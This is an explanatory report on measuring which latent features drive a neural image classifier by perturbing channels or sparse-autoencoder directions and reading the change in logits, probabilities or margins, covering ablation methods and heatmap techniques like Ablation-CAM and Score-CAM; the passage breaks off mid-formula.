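# Finding the Latent Features That Drive a Neural Classifier by Perturbing Them and Measuring Its Confidence

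## What it means to perturb a feature and read the classifier's confidence

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Its accuracy on test pictures does not show what the scores depend on. One way to find out is to change a single internal quantity, leave everything else alone, run the network again and measure how much its confidence in a class changes. Researchers have done this with classifiers of aircraft, faces, birds, street scenes and retinal scans. Often they want to know whether an accurate network relies on the object itself or on something that tends to appear with it.

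### From picture to logits

A classifier computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers produced by the previous layer and computes new ones, called its activations. In a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the picture, each filter in a layer produces a coarse map of activations called a channel (many papers say "unit"). *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a network that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. The network's last stage has 768 channels, each a map of 7 by 7 positions, so it represents a photograph as 49 lists of 768 numbers, one list per position.

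Channels can come to represent recognisable things without being explicitly trained to do so. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, although the training data contained no labels for objects.

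After the last stage, Sharma's network averages each map down to one number, and a final layer combines the 768 averages into 70 logits, one raw score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To measure confidence, an experimenter picks a target class, usually the one the network predicted for the unaltered picture, and tracks that class's logit, its probability, or its margin over the strongest rival. In this report, the confidence signal is whichever of these numbers the experimenter tracks.

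The 768 numbers at one position can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction is any vector in that space, and moving along it can change many channels at once in fixed proportions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines features as directions because a network has fewer neurons than things to represent, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to undo this mixing. Sharma's rewrites each list of 768 numbers as a combination of a few directions from a learned set of 8,192. From here on, a latent feature is a channel or a direction that the experimenter changes as one unit.

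### A feature can be active without mattering

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into boats and cars. One channel near the end of the network responds to open water and another to masts. On a typical boat photograph, the water channel has an activation of 5 and the mast channel 0.4. The boat logit is 0.1 times the water activation plus 10 times the mast activation, or 4.5. The car logit depends on other channels and is 2.

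Setting the weakly active mast channel to zero lowers the boat logit to 0.5 and changes the classifier's answer to "car". The water channel is easier to spot when browsing activations, because it is strong on every boat picture and inactive on nearly every car picture, but setting it to zero lowers the boat logit only to 4.0 and the answer stays "boat".

In this toy case, we can read a channel's effect on the logits from the weights. In a real network, many nonlinear layers can lie between the two, so we have to measure the effect. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from neuroscience to separate what a unit responds to, its receptive field, from what it does to everything downstream, its projective field. Activations show only the receptive field. A channel may be highly active on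 a picture and still lower the predicted class's score.

They also tested whether the difference matters in practice. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they used gradients to estimate how much each channel contributed to the top logit, then deleted the channels that stood out in recurring patterns of contribution. The network stopped recognizing a chosen class after fewer deletions than when they chose channels by patterns of activation. The result was the same on a vision transformer, though deletions were less effective there overall.

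In Sharma's aircraft network, feature 2545 of the sparse autoencoder is a real counterpart to the water channel. The 50 image patches that activate it most strongly all come from photographs of the Boeing 737, and most show the rear landing gear. Setting the feature to zero at all 49 positions lowered the logit of the correct class by only 0.073 on average and changed no prediction. The change was 0.001 for a randomly chosen feature, so the effect is real but tiny. Blurring the photograph around those same patches lowered the logit by 4.3. The region therefore matters a great deal to the classifier, but the feature that activates there hardly matters by itself. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is spread across several features and positions. That seems plausible, so a small effect for one feature is not proof that the classifier has no use for landing gear.

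In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between activation and effect in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. They browsed a public set of 6,144 directions by their most activating images and found one for "trains", which can't distinguish the classes because both are trains. They point out that a direction can top the activation list without affecting the classifier's answer, or decide the answer without ranking near the top. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise concludes from work on language models that a causal claim about a feature requires intervening on it and measuring what changes.

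Activity can still be a useful clue. A common measure is class selectivity, which is the difference between a channel's mean activation on one class and its mean on all the others, divided by the sum of the two. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared this with the damage from removing each channel. Removing one that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. Across the layer, removing more selective channels tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class and less to overall accuracy. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a matching overall result for ResNet-50, where removing the most class-selective channels did less harm than removing random ones. Selectivity is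 therefore a decent guide to which class to check, but not a substitute for removing the channel and measuring the effect.

### Correlation and intervention

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort their field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Observation can mislead when things occur together in the data. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) describe a dataset in which bicycles and cars often appear in the same picture. A good classifier's "bicycle" score may not depend on the cars, in which case erasing them would not change it. A method that looks only at what accompanies a high bicycle score will still identify cars as a reason for it.

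Goyal and colleagues checked this with a small example in which a network had to tell whether the single bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green, so colour strongly predicted the class. Given enough training data, the network still classified by orientation, and switching a bar's colour did not change its prediction. TCAV, an established method for scoring how much a class depends on a concept, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, though it had given zero when the colours were balanced. The researchers think the correlation between colour and class probably caused the high score.

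The formal notation for "flip it and see" is the do-operator, from the study of causal inference. It marks a variable that someone has set by hand, as opposed to one that happened to take a value. With f for the classifier's output, I for the image and C for a concept that is either present (1) or absent (0), Goyal and colleagues define the concept's causal effect as

E[ f(I) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C = 0) ]

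where E is the average over images. Without the "do", the two averages would run over different sets of pictures, which might differ in a hundred other ways. With it, they compare the same scenes with the concept switched on and off.

### The measurement

For a single picture x and a single latent feature k, the calculation is one subtraction:

effect of k on x = s(x) − s(x with feature k perturbed)

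Here s is the confidence signal, and Sharma uses the same form whether s is a logit, a probability or a margin. In the boat example, with s as the boat logit, removing the water channel has an effect of 0.5 and removing the mast channel has an effect of 4. A positive effect means that confidence fell. When the perturbation is a removal, a positive effect means the feature had been supporting the class, and a negative effect means it had been holding the class back. Some authors subtract in the opposite order or drop the sign, so it helps to check the sign convention before comparing two papers.

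"Everything else held fixed" applies to the other inputs to the computation at the point of the change. Activations in later layers must change, because the effect reaches the output through them. The size of the effect also depends on the size of the perturbation, so results from deleting a channel and results from changing it slightly don't belong in the same ranking.

The effect measured on one picture may be specific to that picture, so to make a claim about a whole class, the experimenter averages the effect over many pictures. But opposite effects cancel in an average. If a feature raises the logit by 2 on half the pictures and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero.

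### Inside the classifier, or in an image generator

The feature that the experimenter changes can sit in one of two places, and the results then answer different questions.

Changing a channel inside the classifier shows whether its output depends on that channel. Bau and colleagues found that the four channels most important to the "ski resort" class in their scene network responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set those four of the 512 channels to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. They measured accuracy rather than confidence, but the same logic applies. The drop shows that the network relies on these channels. The evidence that the channels represent snow or trees is separate and comes from comparing their maps with outlines of objects in the pictures.

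Bau and colleagues also studied an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They stress that cause and effect are reversed compared with a classifier. A generator channel that is active where a lamp shade appears helps to produce the lamp shade; it cannot have detected it, because the picture does not exist yet. When they switched off 20 tree channels in a generator of church scenes, the number of tree pixels in its pictures fell by 53.3%.

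With a classifier placed after the generator, we can change one generator channel, render the image again and classify both versions. If G is the generator and z the settings of its channels, the effect on the classifier's score s is s(G(z)) − s(G(z with channel k changed)). This method doesn't alter the classifier's internals, so it shows which visible changes the classifier responds to but not which of its own channels produce the response. Bender and colleagues similarly shift the representation in a separate image network along one direction, turn the result back into an image and run the classifier on it.

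Editing a feature inside the classifier can create a combination of activations that no photograph would produce, and the later layers may behave oddly for that reason alone. Editing a channel in a generator produces an image that a person can inspect, but this only tests changes the generator can produce, and one channel may alter two things together, such as glasses and the shading around them.

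### The steps the methods share

Most of the methods follow roughly the same routine, wherever the feature lies. Two good examples that work through a generator are AttFind, the search procedure in *Explaining in Style* (2021), and Detect, the testing system in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026).

1. Choose candidate features. AttFind tries every channel of the generator's style vector, the list of numbers that controls how each picture looks. Detect first uses a quick estimate of sensitivity to discard most of them.
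2. Perturb each candidate by itself, by removing it or by pushing it up or down.
3. Run the rest of the computation and record the effect on the confidence signal.
4. Average over inputs, if the claim is to cover more than one picture. A footnote in *Explaining in Style* describes AttFind's average as an estimate of the average causal effect, the quantity that Goyal and colleagues define.
5. Apply a threshold, and keep the features whose effect exceeds it.
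6. Inspect what survives. A person, or a model that handles both images and text, compares pictures with and without the change and puts a name to it.

The last step requires judgement, because a large effect does not make a feature a legitimate reason for the answer. Chen and colleagues show this with a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. Edits to the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered its confidence, and some produced a wrong answer. These features are influential but spurious, since none of them bears on whether the person is wearing glasses. *Explaining in Style* also warns against using such edits to draw conclusions about real objects. If a change to a photographed leaf raises the classifier's score for "sick", real leaves with the same mark may still be healthy.

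## Choosing the output to measure

The size of an effect depends on which number the experimenter reads from the classifier's output. One perturbation can lower a class's logit a long way and leave its probability exactly where it was. Let z_1, ..., z_n be the logits of the n classes and t the target class. Researchers mostly choose among five confidence signals:

- Target logit: z_t.
- Softmax probability: p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_i), where the sum runs over all n classes.
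- Log-probability: log p_t = z_t − log Σ exp(z_i).
- Margin: z_t minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the classifier predicts t and negative when it predicts something else.
- Label change: 1 if the perturbation changes which class has the highest logit, 0 if it doesn't.

The table shows these for a three-class classifier whose first class is the target. Each number is an effect, so positive values again mean lost confidence.

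| Logits before | Logits after | Target logit | Probability | Log-probability | Margin | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 1) | (5, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.060 | 0.06 | 3 | no |
| (3, 2, 1) | (0, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.575 | 2.00 | 3 | yes |
| (8, 2, 1) | (5, −1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| (3, 2, 1) | (3, 5, 1) | 0 | 0.548 | 1.74 | 3 | yes |
| (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 2) | 0 | 0.089 | 0.14 | 0 | no |

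### Probabilities flatten at both ends

In the first two rows, the target logit falls by 3 and the other logits don't change. Starting from (8, 2, 1), the target's probability drops from about 0.997 to 0.936, a change that is easy to dismiss. Starting from (3, 2, 1), it drops from about 0.665 to 0.090, and the classifier predicts a different class.

When the target logit changes by a small amount, the target probability p_t changes by p_t(1 − p_t) times that amount. This factor is 0.22 at a probability of 0.665 but only 0.0034 at 0.997, about 66 times smaller. Because of this flattening, called saturation, removing a feature that supplies a lot of evidence may hardly move the probability on the pictures the classifier is most confident about.

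Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, measure contributions to the logit because the sigmoid that follows it can distort them. In an extreme case, two inputs, both starting at zero, add up to a logit, which the sigmoid squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. If the inputs become 50 and 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and the first input gets credit for the whole rise of about 0.5. If they become 100 and 100, the output still rises by about 0.5, but the inputs split the credit equally, so the first gets only 0.25 even though it now adds twice as much to the logit.

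The curve is just as flat near zero, which can hide features that count against a class. The clearest evidence comes from a study of language models, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". They altered each sentence so that the model no longer favoured the right name, then restored one internal component at a time to its original activation and measured the change. Earlier work had found two attention heads (components that move information between words) that work against the right name. The alteration had already lowered that name's probability to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03, and one of the two heads missed the cut-off for detection. When they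 measured the difference between the two names' logits instead, they detected both heads.

Log-probability solves the problem when p_t is near zero but not when it is near one. Its factor is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 for an unlikely class and close to 0 for a nearly certain one, so log-probability falls by only 0.06 in the first row. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a practical guide for work on language models, lists this saturation among the measure's main flaws.

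### Logits can all move together

The raw logit doesn't saturate, but it can change even when the classifier's confidence doesn't. In the third row, all three logits fall by 3. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax formula by exp(−3), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so every probability stays the same. An experimenter who recorded only the target logit would still report a drop of 3.

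Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a network that behaves this way. They took VGG19, a standard image classifier, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original on every picture. But when they used the logit of "soccer ball" to map which parts of a photograph mattered, the map highlighted the top left corner instead of the ball. Maps based on the probability were the same as the original network's. By the same reasoning, deleting a channel that is active in that corner could sharply lower every logit by changing the added term, and that drop alone would not affect any decision.

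This network was deliberately constructed. In the two papers discussed here, Lerma and Lucas don't measure how far logits drift together in ordinary networks. They do point out that training doesn't prevent this drift, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and so doesn't constrain an amount added equally to all the logits. Two training runs could end with the same probabilities but quite different logits.

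One remedy is to subtract the average logit over all classes from the target logit. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) observes that a neuron which adds equally to every logit has no effect on the softmax output, and centres the weights so that such a neuron scores zero. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same correction to their contribution scores. In the third row, the centred target logit doesn't change. In the first row, the target logit falls by 3 and the average falls by 1, so the centred logit falls by 2.

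The target logit can also fail by staying the same when the prediction changes. In the fourth row, a rival class's logit rises by 3, and that class becomes the prediction.

### The margin and the change of label

The margin works in both cases. If the perturbation adds the same amount to every logit, that amount cancels in the subtraction, and raising the strongest rival's logit reduces the margin as much as lowering the target's logit by the same amount. The margin also doesn't saturate, so it falls by 3 in each of the first two rows.

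The margin still misses some changes. In the fifth row, the weakest class rises to tie with the runner-up, which lowers the target's probability by 9 percentage points but leaves the margin at 1. The strongest rival may also change from one picture to the next, or during a single perturbation. If the logits go from (3, 2, 1) to (3, −1, 1), the second class loses 3, but the margin grows only from 1 to 2 because the third class is now the runner-up. An experimenter studying a particular confusion can avoid this by fixing the rival in advance. The language-model literature calls this measure the "logit difference", and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when signals conflict. They warn that crude damage to a network, which pushes its outputs towards uniform, can also change the logit difference. When the perturbation removes a feature from a correctly classified picture, such damage lowers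 both the margin and the probability, so changing the signal won't solve this problem.

A change of label is the easiest signal to explain, and it matters most if someone will act on the classifier's answer. But it discards the size of every effect too small to cross the decision boundary. If ten features each remove a tenth of the margin, testing them one at a time may produce no label changes. If a picture already sits near the boundary, perturbing a trivial feature can change the label and make that feature look important. Accuracy has the same weakness because it only counts right and wrong labels. Huang (2026) notes in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that accuracy cannot fall below zero and can hide lost confidence near 100%.

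*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) directly compares a logit with a change of label. Flovik took the sparse-autoencoder feature most typical of each class and gradually weakened its influence on the classifier's final layer. He recorded how much weakening brought the target logit, without its constant bias term, down to zero, and how much brought accuracy on the class down to 50%, which is roughly where a rival overtakes the target on a typical picture. The two amounts were close in ResNet-18, a convolutional network, but in a vision transformer the rival overtook the target with noticeably less weakening than it took to bring the logit to zero. Flovik suggests that the transformer's logits are less spread out, so a smaller change is enough. His result also fits the argument about shared shifts, because with several classes zero has no special meaning on the logit scale, and a class can lose with a positive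 logit or win with a negative one.

### Classifiers with a single logit

Many yes-or-no classifiers output only one logit, z. The probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), and the classifier answers "yes" when z is positive. A softmax over the pair (z, 0) gives the same probability, so z is already the margin between "yes" and "no", and the problem of a shared shift does not arise.

With a single logit z, the direction that lowers confidence depends on the sign of z. At z = 3 the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.953, and at z = −3 it gives "no" the same probability. Lowering confidence means moving z towards zero, which is down in the first case and up in the second. Chen and colleagues' Detect handles this by multiplying the step by the sign of the logit, so a picture classified as "no glasses" gets a push that raises z. With several classes, Detect always pushes a channel in the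 direction that lowers the target logit.

A perturbation may also move z past zero, for example from 1 to −2. Measuring confidence as the distance from zero would then show an increase from 1 to 2, even though the classifier's prediction has flipped. Fixing the sign according to the original prediction avoids this error and gives an effect of 1 − (−2) = 3.

### What temperature does

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive constant T before the softmax. Practitioners usually apply it after training so that the probabilities better match how often the classifier is right. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The predicted labels stay the same because scaling doesn't change the order of the logits.

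Effects on the target logit and the margin are divided by T, so the ranking of features by either measure doesn't change. Effects on probability can grow or shrink, which can change the ranking. With T = 2, the drop in the first row of the table grows from 0.060 to 0.190, while the drop in the second row shrinks from 0.575 to 0.320. With T = 4, the drops are 0.172 and 0.165, so the first row now has the larger one. Effects on log-probability can also grow or shrink. With T = 2, the first row's effect grows from 0.06 to 0.23 and the second row's shrinks from 2 to 1.

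A fixed threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the logits. Suppose a feature counts as influential when it lowers the margin by more than 2. A feature that lowers the margin by 3 at T = 1 meets this threshold, but at T = 2 it lowers the margin by only 1.5 and no longer does, even though the two classifiers predict the same class for every picture.

Expressing the threshold as a fraction of the starting value cancels T. Detect uses such a threshold to find spurious features, with a cut-off of 40% of the original logit. For a classifier with several logits, however, the result still depends on where zero is set on the logit scale, which is arbitrary. If the target logit falls by 3, it loses 37.5% of its value when the logits are (8, 2, 1) but 75% when they are (4, −2, −3), although both sets give the same probabilities. As a fraction of the margin, the fall is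 50% in both cases.

### What the main methods use, and why

*Explaining in Style* uses logits in its search procedure, with the brief justification that they are often preferred for explaining classifiers. It cites two works for this, one of them by Shrikumar and colleagues, so the underlying argument is probably saturation. Chen and colleagues choose the target logit because it measures confidence directly, without normalisation. This reason works well for their glasses classifier, which has one logit, but it is weaker for their classifier of 78 dog breeds, because normalisation removes a shift shared by all the logits. Bender and colleagues use the margin between two classes to pick candidate directions, then rank those directions by how often an edited image changes the real classifier's label.

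Researchers who study language models tend to prefer the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend it because it is unaffected by components that raise every name's logit equally, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers it to counting changed predictions. The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. When Zhang and Nanda traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, effects at the last word-piece of the subject's name were 4.33 times those at the middle pieces when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

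Lerma and Lucas (2023) make a serious case for measuring probabilities in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* They argue that because training minimises −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, that one probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss, whereas capturing it with logits requires all n of them, one per class. They make an exception for methods whose gradients vanish under saturation.

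Measuring the probability is closely related to measuring logits. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), which describes the choice between them as still debated, proves that for one popular kind of heatmap, the probability version is a weighted sum of differences between the target's logit map and the other classes' maps. By the same algebra, a small perturbation changes the target's probability p_t by approximately p_t Σ p_k(Δz_t − Δz_k), where the sum is over the other classes k and Δz is the change in a logit. The most likely of the other classes get the most weight, but all the weights shrink as the classifier becomes certain. For ranking features, the margin looks like the better default, and the target logit alone is hard to justify when there are more than two classes.

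### Comparing images, classes and models

Within one classifier, margin effects from different pictures share a unit, so it makes sense to average them. The average doesn't show how many answers would change, because pictures start at different distances from the boundary. Dividing each effect by the picture's starting margin helps account for this. The result is 0.5 in the first row of the table and 3 in the second, and any value above 1 means the label has changed. Zhang and Nanda normalise in a similar way, dividing by the gap between the original and altered sentences. The ratio becomes erratic for pictures that start very near the boundary, so those need separate treatment.

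Margins are harder to compare between classes, since each class has a different closest competitor. A bird species that looks much like another will tend to start with small margins, so its label will change easily whichever feature the experimenter removes. The probability that corresponds to a given margin also depends on the number of classes. A margin of 8 means a probability of 0.9997 with two classes, but only about 0.75 with a thousand if the other 999 are tied.

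The scale of the logits may differ between models for reasons unrelated to any feature. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives this as a reason to use probabilities when comparing language models. Their range from 0 to 1 is convenient, but the temperature example shows that probabilities still depend on the scale of the logits. A constant scale factor doesn't affect label changes, margin changes expressed as fractions of the starting margin, or the ranking of features by margin effect within each model, so these can be compared between models.

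Saving every logit before and after each perturbation lets anyone compute all five signals later. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at several signals, since the extra ones take very little computation compared with running the network, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone.

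## Ablating channels inside the classifier

To ablate a channel, an experimenter runs the classifier on a picture up to the chosen layer, overwrites that channel's activation map, and runs the remaining layers on the altered activations to get the logits. The weights don't change. The experimenter's choice of replacement values can determine whether the channel counts as influential.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

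Zero ablation sets every position of the channel's map to 0. Mean ablation replaces the map's values with the channel's average activation, which the experimenter computes beforehand over a reference set of pictures. Resample ablation replaces the map with the same channel's map from a second picture, called the donor. The experimenter runs the classifier on the donor, copies that map into the first picture's run, then repeats this with other donors and averages the effects.

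In the toy classifier of boats and cars, the mast channel had an activation of 0.4 and a weight of 10, so it added 4 to the boat logit. The water channel added 0.5, for a total of 4.5. The car logit was 2. If half of the reference pictures show boats, with an average mast activation of 0.4, and half show cars, with a mast activation of 0, the mean mast activation is 0.2.

| What replaces the mast activation | New activation | Boat logit | Effect | Answer |
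|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original run) | 0.4 | 4.5 | | boat |
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | car |
| Mean | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2 | boat |
| Value from a car picture | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | car |
| Value from a boat with taller masts | 0.6 | 6.5 | −2 | boat |

Zero ablation measures everything the channel contributes, while mean ablation measures only what it contributes beyond its average. The difference is largest for a channel with the same activation on every picture. Zeroing it may lower the logit a lot, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing, because the channel is constant and carries no information about the picture.

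Resampling the mast channel also gives an effect of 2 when averaged over all donors. This matches mean ablation because the boat logit is linear in the mast activation. The two can differ when there are nonlinear layers between the channel and the logit. Resampling also shows how the effect varies between donors, which the mean does not. Every car donor changes the answer, but most boat donors don't.

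### Activations the network never saw in training

The standard objection to zero ablation is that it may give the later layers activations unlike those that real images produced during training. If a channel's activation is always between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 moves the next layer's input far outside its usual range, and confidence may fall regardless of what the channel represents.

How much this matters depends on the channel. Many networks pass each activation through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so their channels often output 0. Zero is an ordinary value for such a channel, and only its combination with the other channels' values is new, for example when the sail and hull channels are active but the mast channel is not.

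In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) use mean ablation for this reason. They argue that it blocks the information passing through a channel while preserving the average signal leaving the layer, which zeroing changes. But a channel may never take its mean value, as when it is usually at either 0 or 5 and its mean is 2.5. Mean ablation also gives the channel's map the same value at every position, which is unusual.

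Resampling is more realistic, because it replaces the channel's map with one the channel produced on another picture, the donor. The only remaining mismatch is between channels. For example, the donor's map may place masts in a corner where every other channel responds to trees. The donor can also add evidence of its own, so the effect no longer comes only from removing the original map.

Choosing donors that resemble the original picture in every other channel would make the combination realistic, but they would probably have nearly the same value in the ablated channel too, making the perturbation very small. This trade-off looks unavoidable, since changing one channel without the others that usually change with it creates a combination that seldom occurs. A high rank under all three replacements is stronger evidence that a channel matters than an effect that appears only when the channel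 is zeroed.

### Removing one channel at a time

Early ablation studies mostly set channels to zero and measured accuracy. Zhou and colleagues, whose bed channel appeared earlier, trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, separately on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and Places (365 scene classes). They removed each channel by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, then tested the network on held-out images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places. They recorded how much accuracy fell overall and in the class where it fell most.

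In the three convolutional layers of AlexNet plotted for Places, removing a single channel never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. In the last of these layers, though, removing any one of more than half the channels reduced some class's accuracy by over 10%. The largest drop came from removing a channel that responds to waterfalls, which lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50% and also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring". Overall accuracy changes little because a loss of 50 points in one class out of 365 lowers it by only 0.14 points.

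The largest of 365 noisy differences will usually be above zero even for a useless channel, so the damage to the worst-hit class needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues measured the damage from deleting a random direction instead of a channel, which they did by rotating the layer's activation space at random, zeroing one coordinate and rotating back. Deleting channels did more damage to the worst-hit class than deleting random directions.

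They also removed channels cumulatively, choosing at each step the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random channels made almost no difference. Some of that gap arises because the search picks the most harmful channel every time, but noise is unlikely to account for all of it.

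When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, randomly switching off half of the channels in each batch, ablation did much less damage to the worst-hit classes. They conclude that dropout spreads class information across channels. Another possible reason is that the network was trained with channels missing, so the off-distribution objection applies to it less.

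The finding that removing one channel barely affects overall accuracy also depends on having many channels. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network on handwritten digits whose first hidden layer had only 20 channels. Its accuracy was 94.6%. Removing one channel lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. Removing a different channel lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7.

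### Conductance and the channels behind one prediction

Accuracy is measured over a whole test set. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduces conductance, a measure of how much each channel matters for a single picture, and uses ablation to check it.

Imagine fading in a picture from black in tiny steps. At each step a channel's activation changes slightly, and the class score changes partly because of it. Conductance adds up the part of the score change that passes through the channel. With F for the class score, x for the picture, x′ for the black image and y for an activation,

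Cond(y) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂x_i) dα

where i runs over the pixel values and the gradients come from the partly faded image x′ + α(x − x′). For a convolutional channel, the experimenter sums this over the positions of its map. The conductances in one layer add up to F(x) − F(x′).

The fading deals with saturation. Suppose a network computes y = 2x and outputs y capped at 1. At x = 1 the output is capped, so its gradient with respect to y is zero, and so is the gradient multiplied by the activation, a common shortcut. Yet setting y to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Conductance attributes the full 1 to y because it also counts the part of the path where the output was still rising.

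Dhamdhere and colleagues applied this to 100 ImageNet pictures and a network with 5,484 channels in the layers they studied. The prediction changed after they removed an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels. Only three pictures needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. They compared conductance with an earlier measure, internal influence, which averages the gradient along the same path but ignores how much the channel changes. Removing the ten channels with the highest internal influence changed the prediction on only five pictures.

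A small loss of evidence can change the label of a picture near the decision boundary, so the figure of 3.7 doesn't mean that four channels hold all the evidence for a class.

The same study also correlates channel scores with a different quantity, the drop in the predicted class's logit when a single channel is removed. Across the top-ranked channels, the correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence and 0.07 for plain activation. Dhamdhere and colleagues had warned that this test favours gradient times activation, since removing one channel is close to taking a discrete gradient. That is a fair defence of conductance as a measure of importance, but gradient times activation was still better at predicting the effects of single ablations in this test.

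### Ablation as a weight for heatmaps

A class activation map is a heatmap made by adding up a layer's channel maps, each weighted by its importance to a class. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, takes the weights from gradients. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, take them from ablation instead. As *Cluster-CAM* (2023) restates the rule, the weight of channel k is

w_k = (y − y_k) / y

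where y is the class score and y_k is the score after zeroing the channel. *Feature Activation Map* (2023) gives the heatmap as ReLU(Σ w_k A_k), with A_k for the channel's map. In the boat example, the water channel's weight is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11, and the mast channel's is 0.89.

Dividing by y doesn't change the ranking within one picture if y is positive. But if y is a logit, it can be negative, especially for a class the network did not predict. Every weight then changes sign, and the ReLU keeps the regions that count against the class. This is a weakness in the formula because the zero point of a multi-class logit is arbitrary.

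The method also needs one run of the network per channel, while a gradient method needs only one run in total. *Cluster-CAM* puts the number at hundreds or even thousands of runs. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes a later variant called Ablation-CAM++ that saves time by grouping the maps recursively. The extra runs don't always improve the results much. Desai's supplement to *Ablation-CAM* (2020) reports almost the same performance for Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. That network averages each of its last channels and computes the logits from the averages with one linear layer, so zeroing a channel subtracts its average activation times its weight from a logit, and the gradient already gives that weight.

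Score-CAM looks similar but never alters a channel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, enlarge the channel's map to the size of the picture, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and use it as a mask on the picture itself. The channel-wise increase of confidence is

C_k = f(X ∘ H_k) − f(X_b)

where f is the class score, X the picture, H_k the mask, ∘ multiplication pixel by pixel, and X_b a baseline picture, in their experiments all zeros. C_k is high when the region where the channel is active is enough, by itself, to produce a high score. This says nothing about whether the classifier uses the channel. A channel with no connection at all to the later layers would score well if its map happened to cover the boat.

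The final weights are a softmax over the channels' scores. The softmax cancels the baseline term and makes every weight positive, so no channel can count against a class. Wang and colleagues still found it useful. On a picture with a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covered both animals when they used the raw scores as weights, but separated them after the softmax. They also tested the heatmaps on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by hiding half of the pixels and keeping the region each map highlighted. The class score fell by 31.5% on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This is good evidence about regions of the picture, but it doesn't measure the influence of channels.

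### Searching for a sufficient set of channels

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, look for a whole set of channels at once. Their mask m has one number between 0 and 1 per channel, which multiplies that channel's map. If the experimenter wants to keep a channels, the best mask is

m_a = argmax over m of [ F(m ⊗ A) − λ R_a(m) ]

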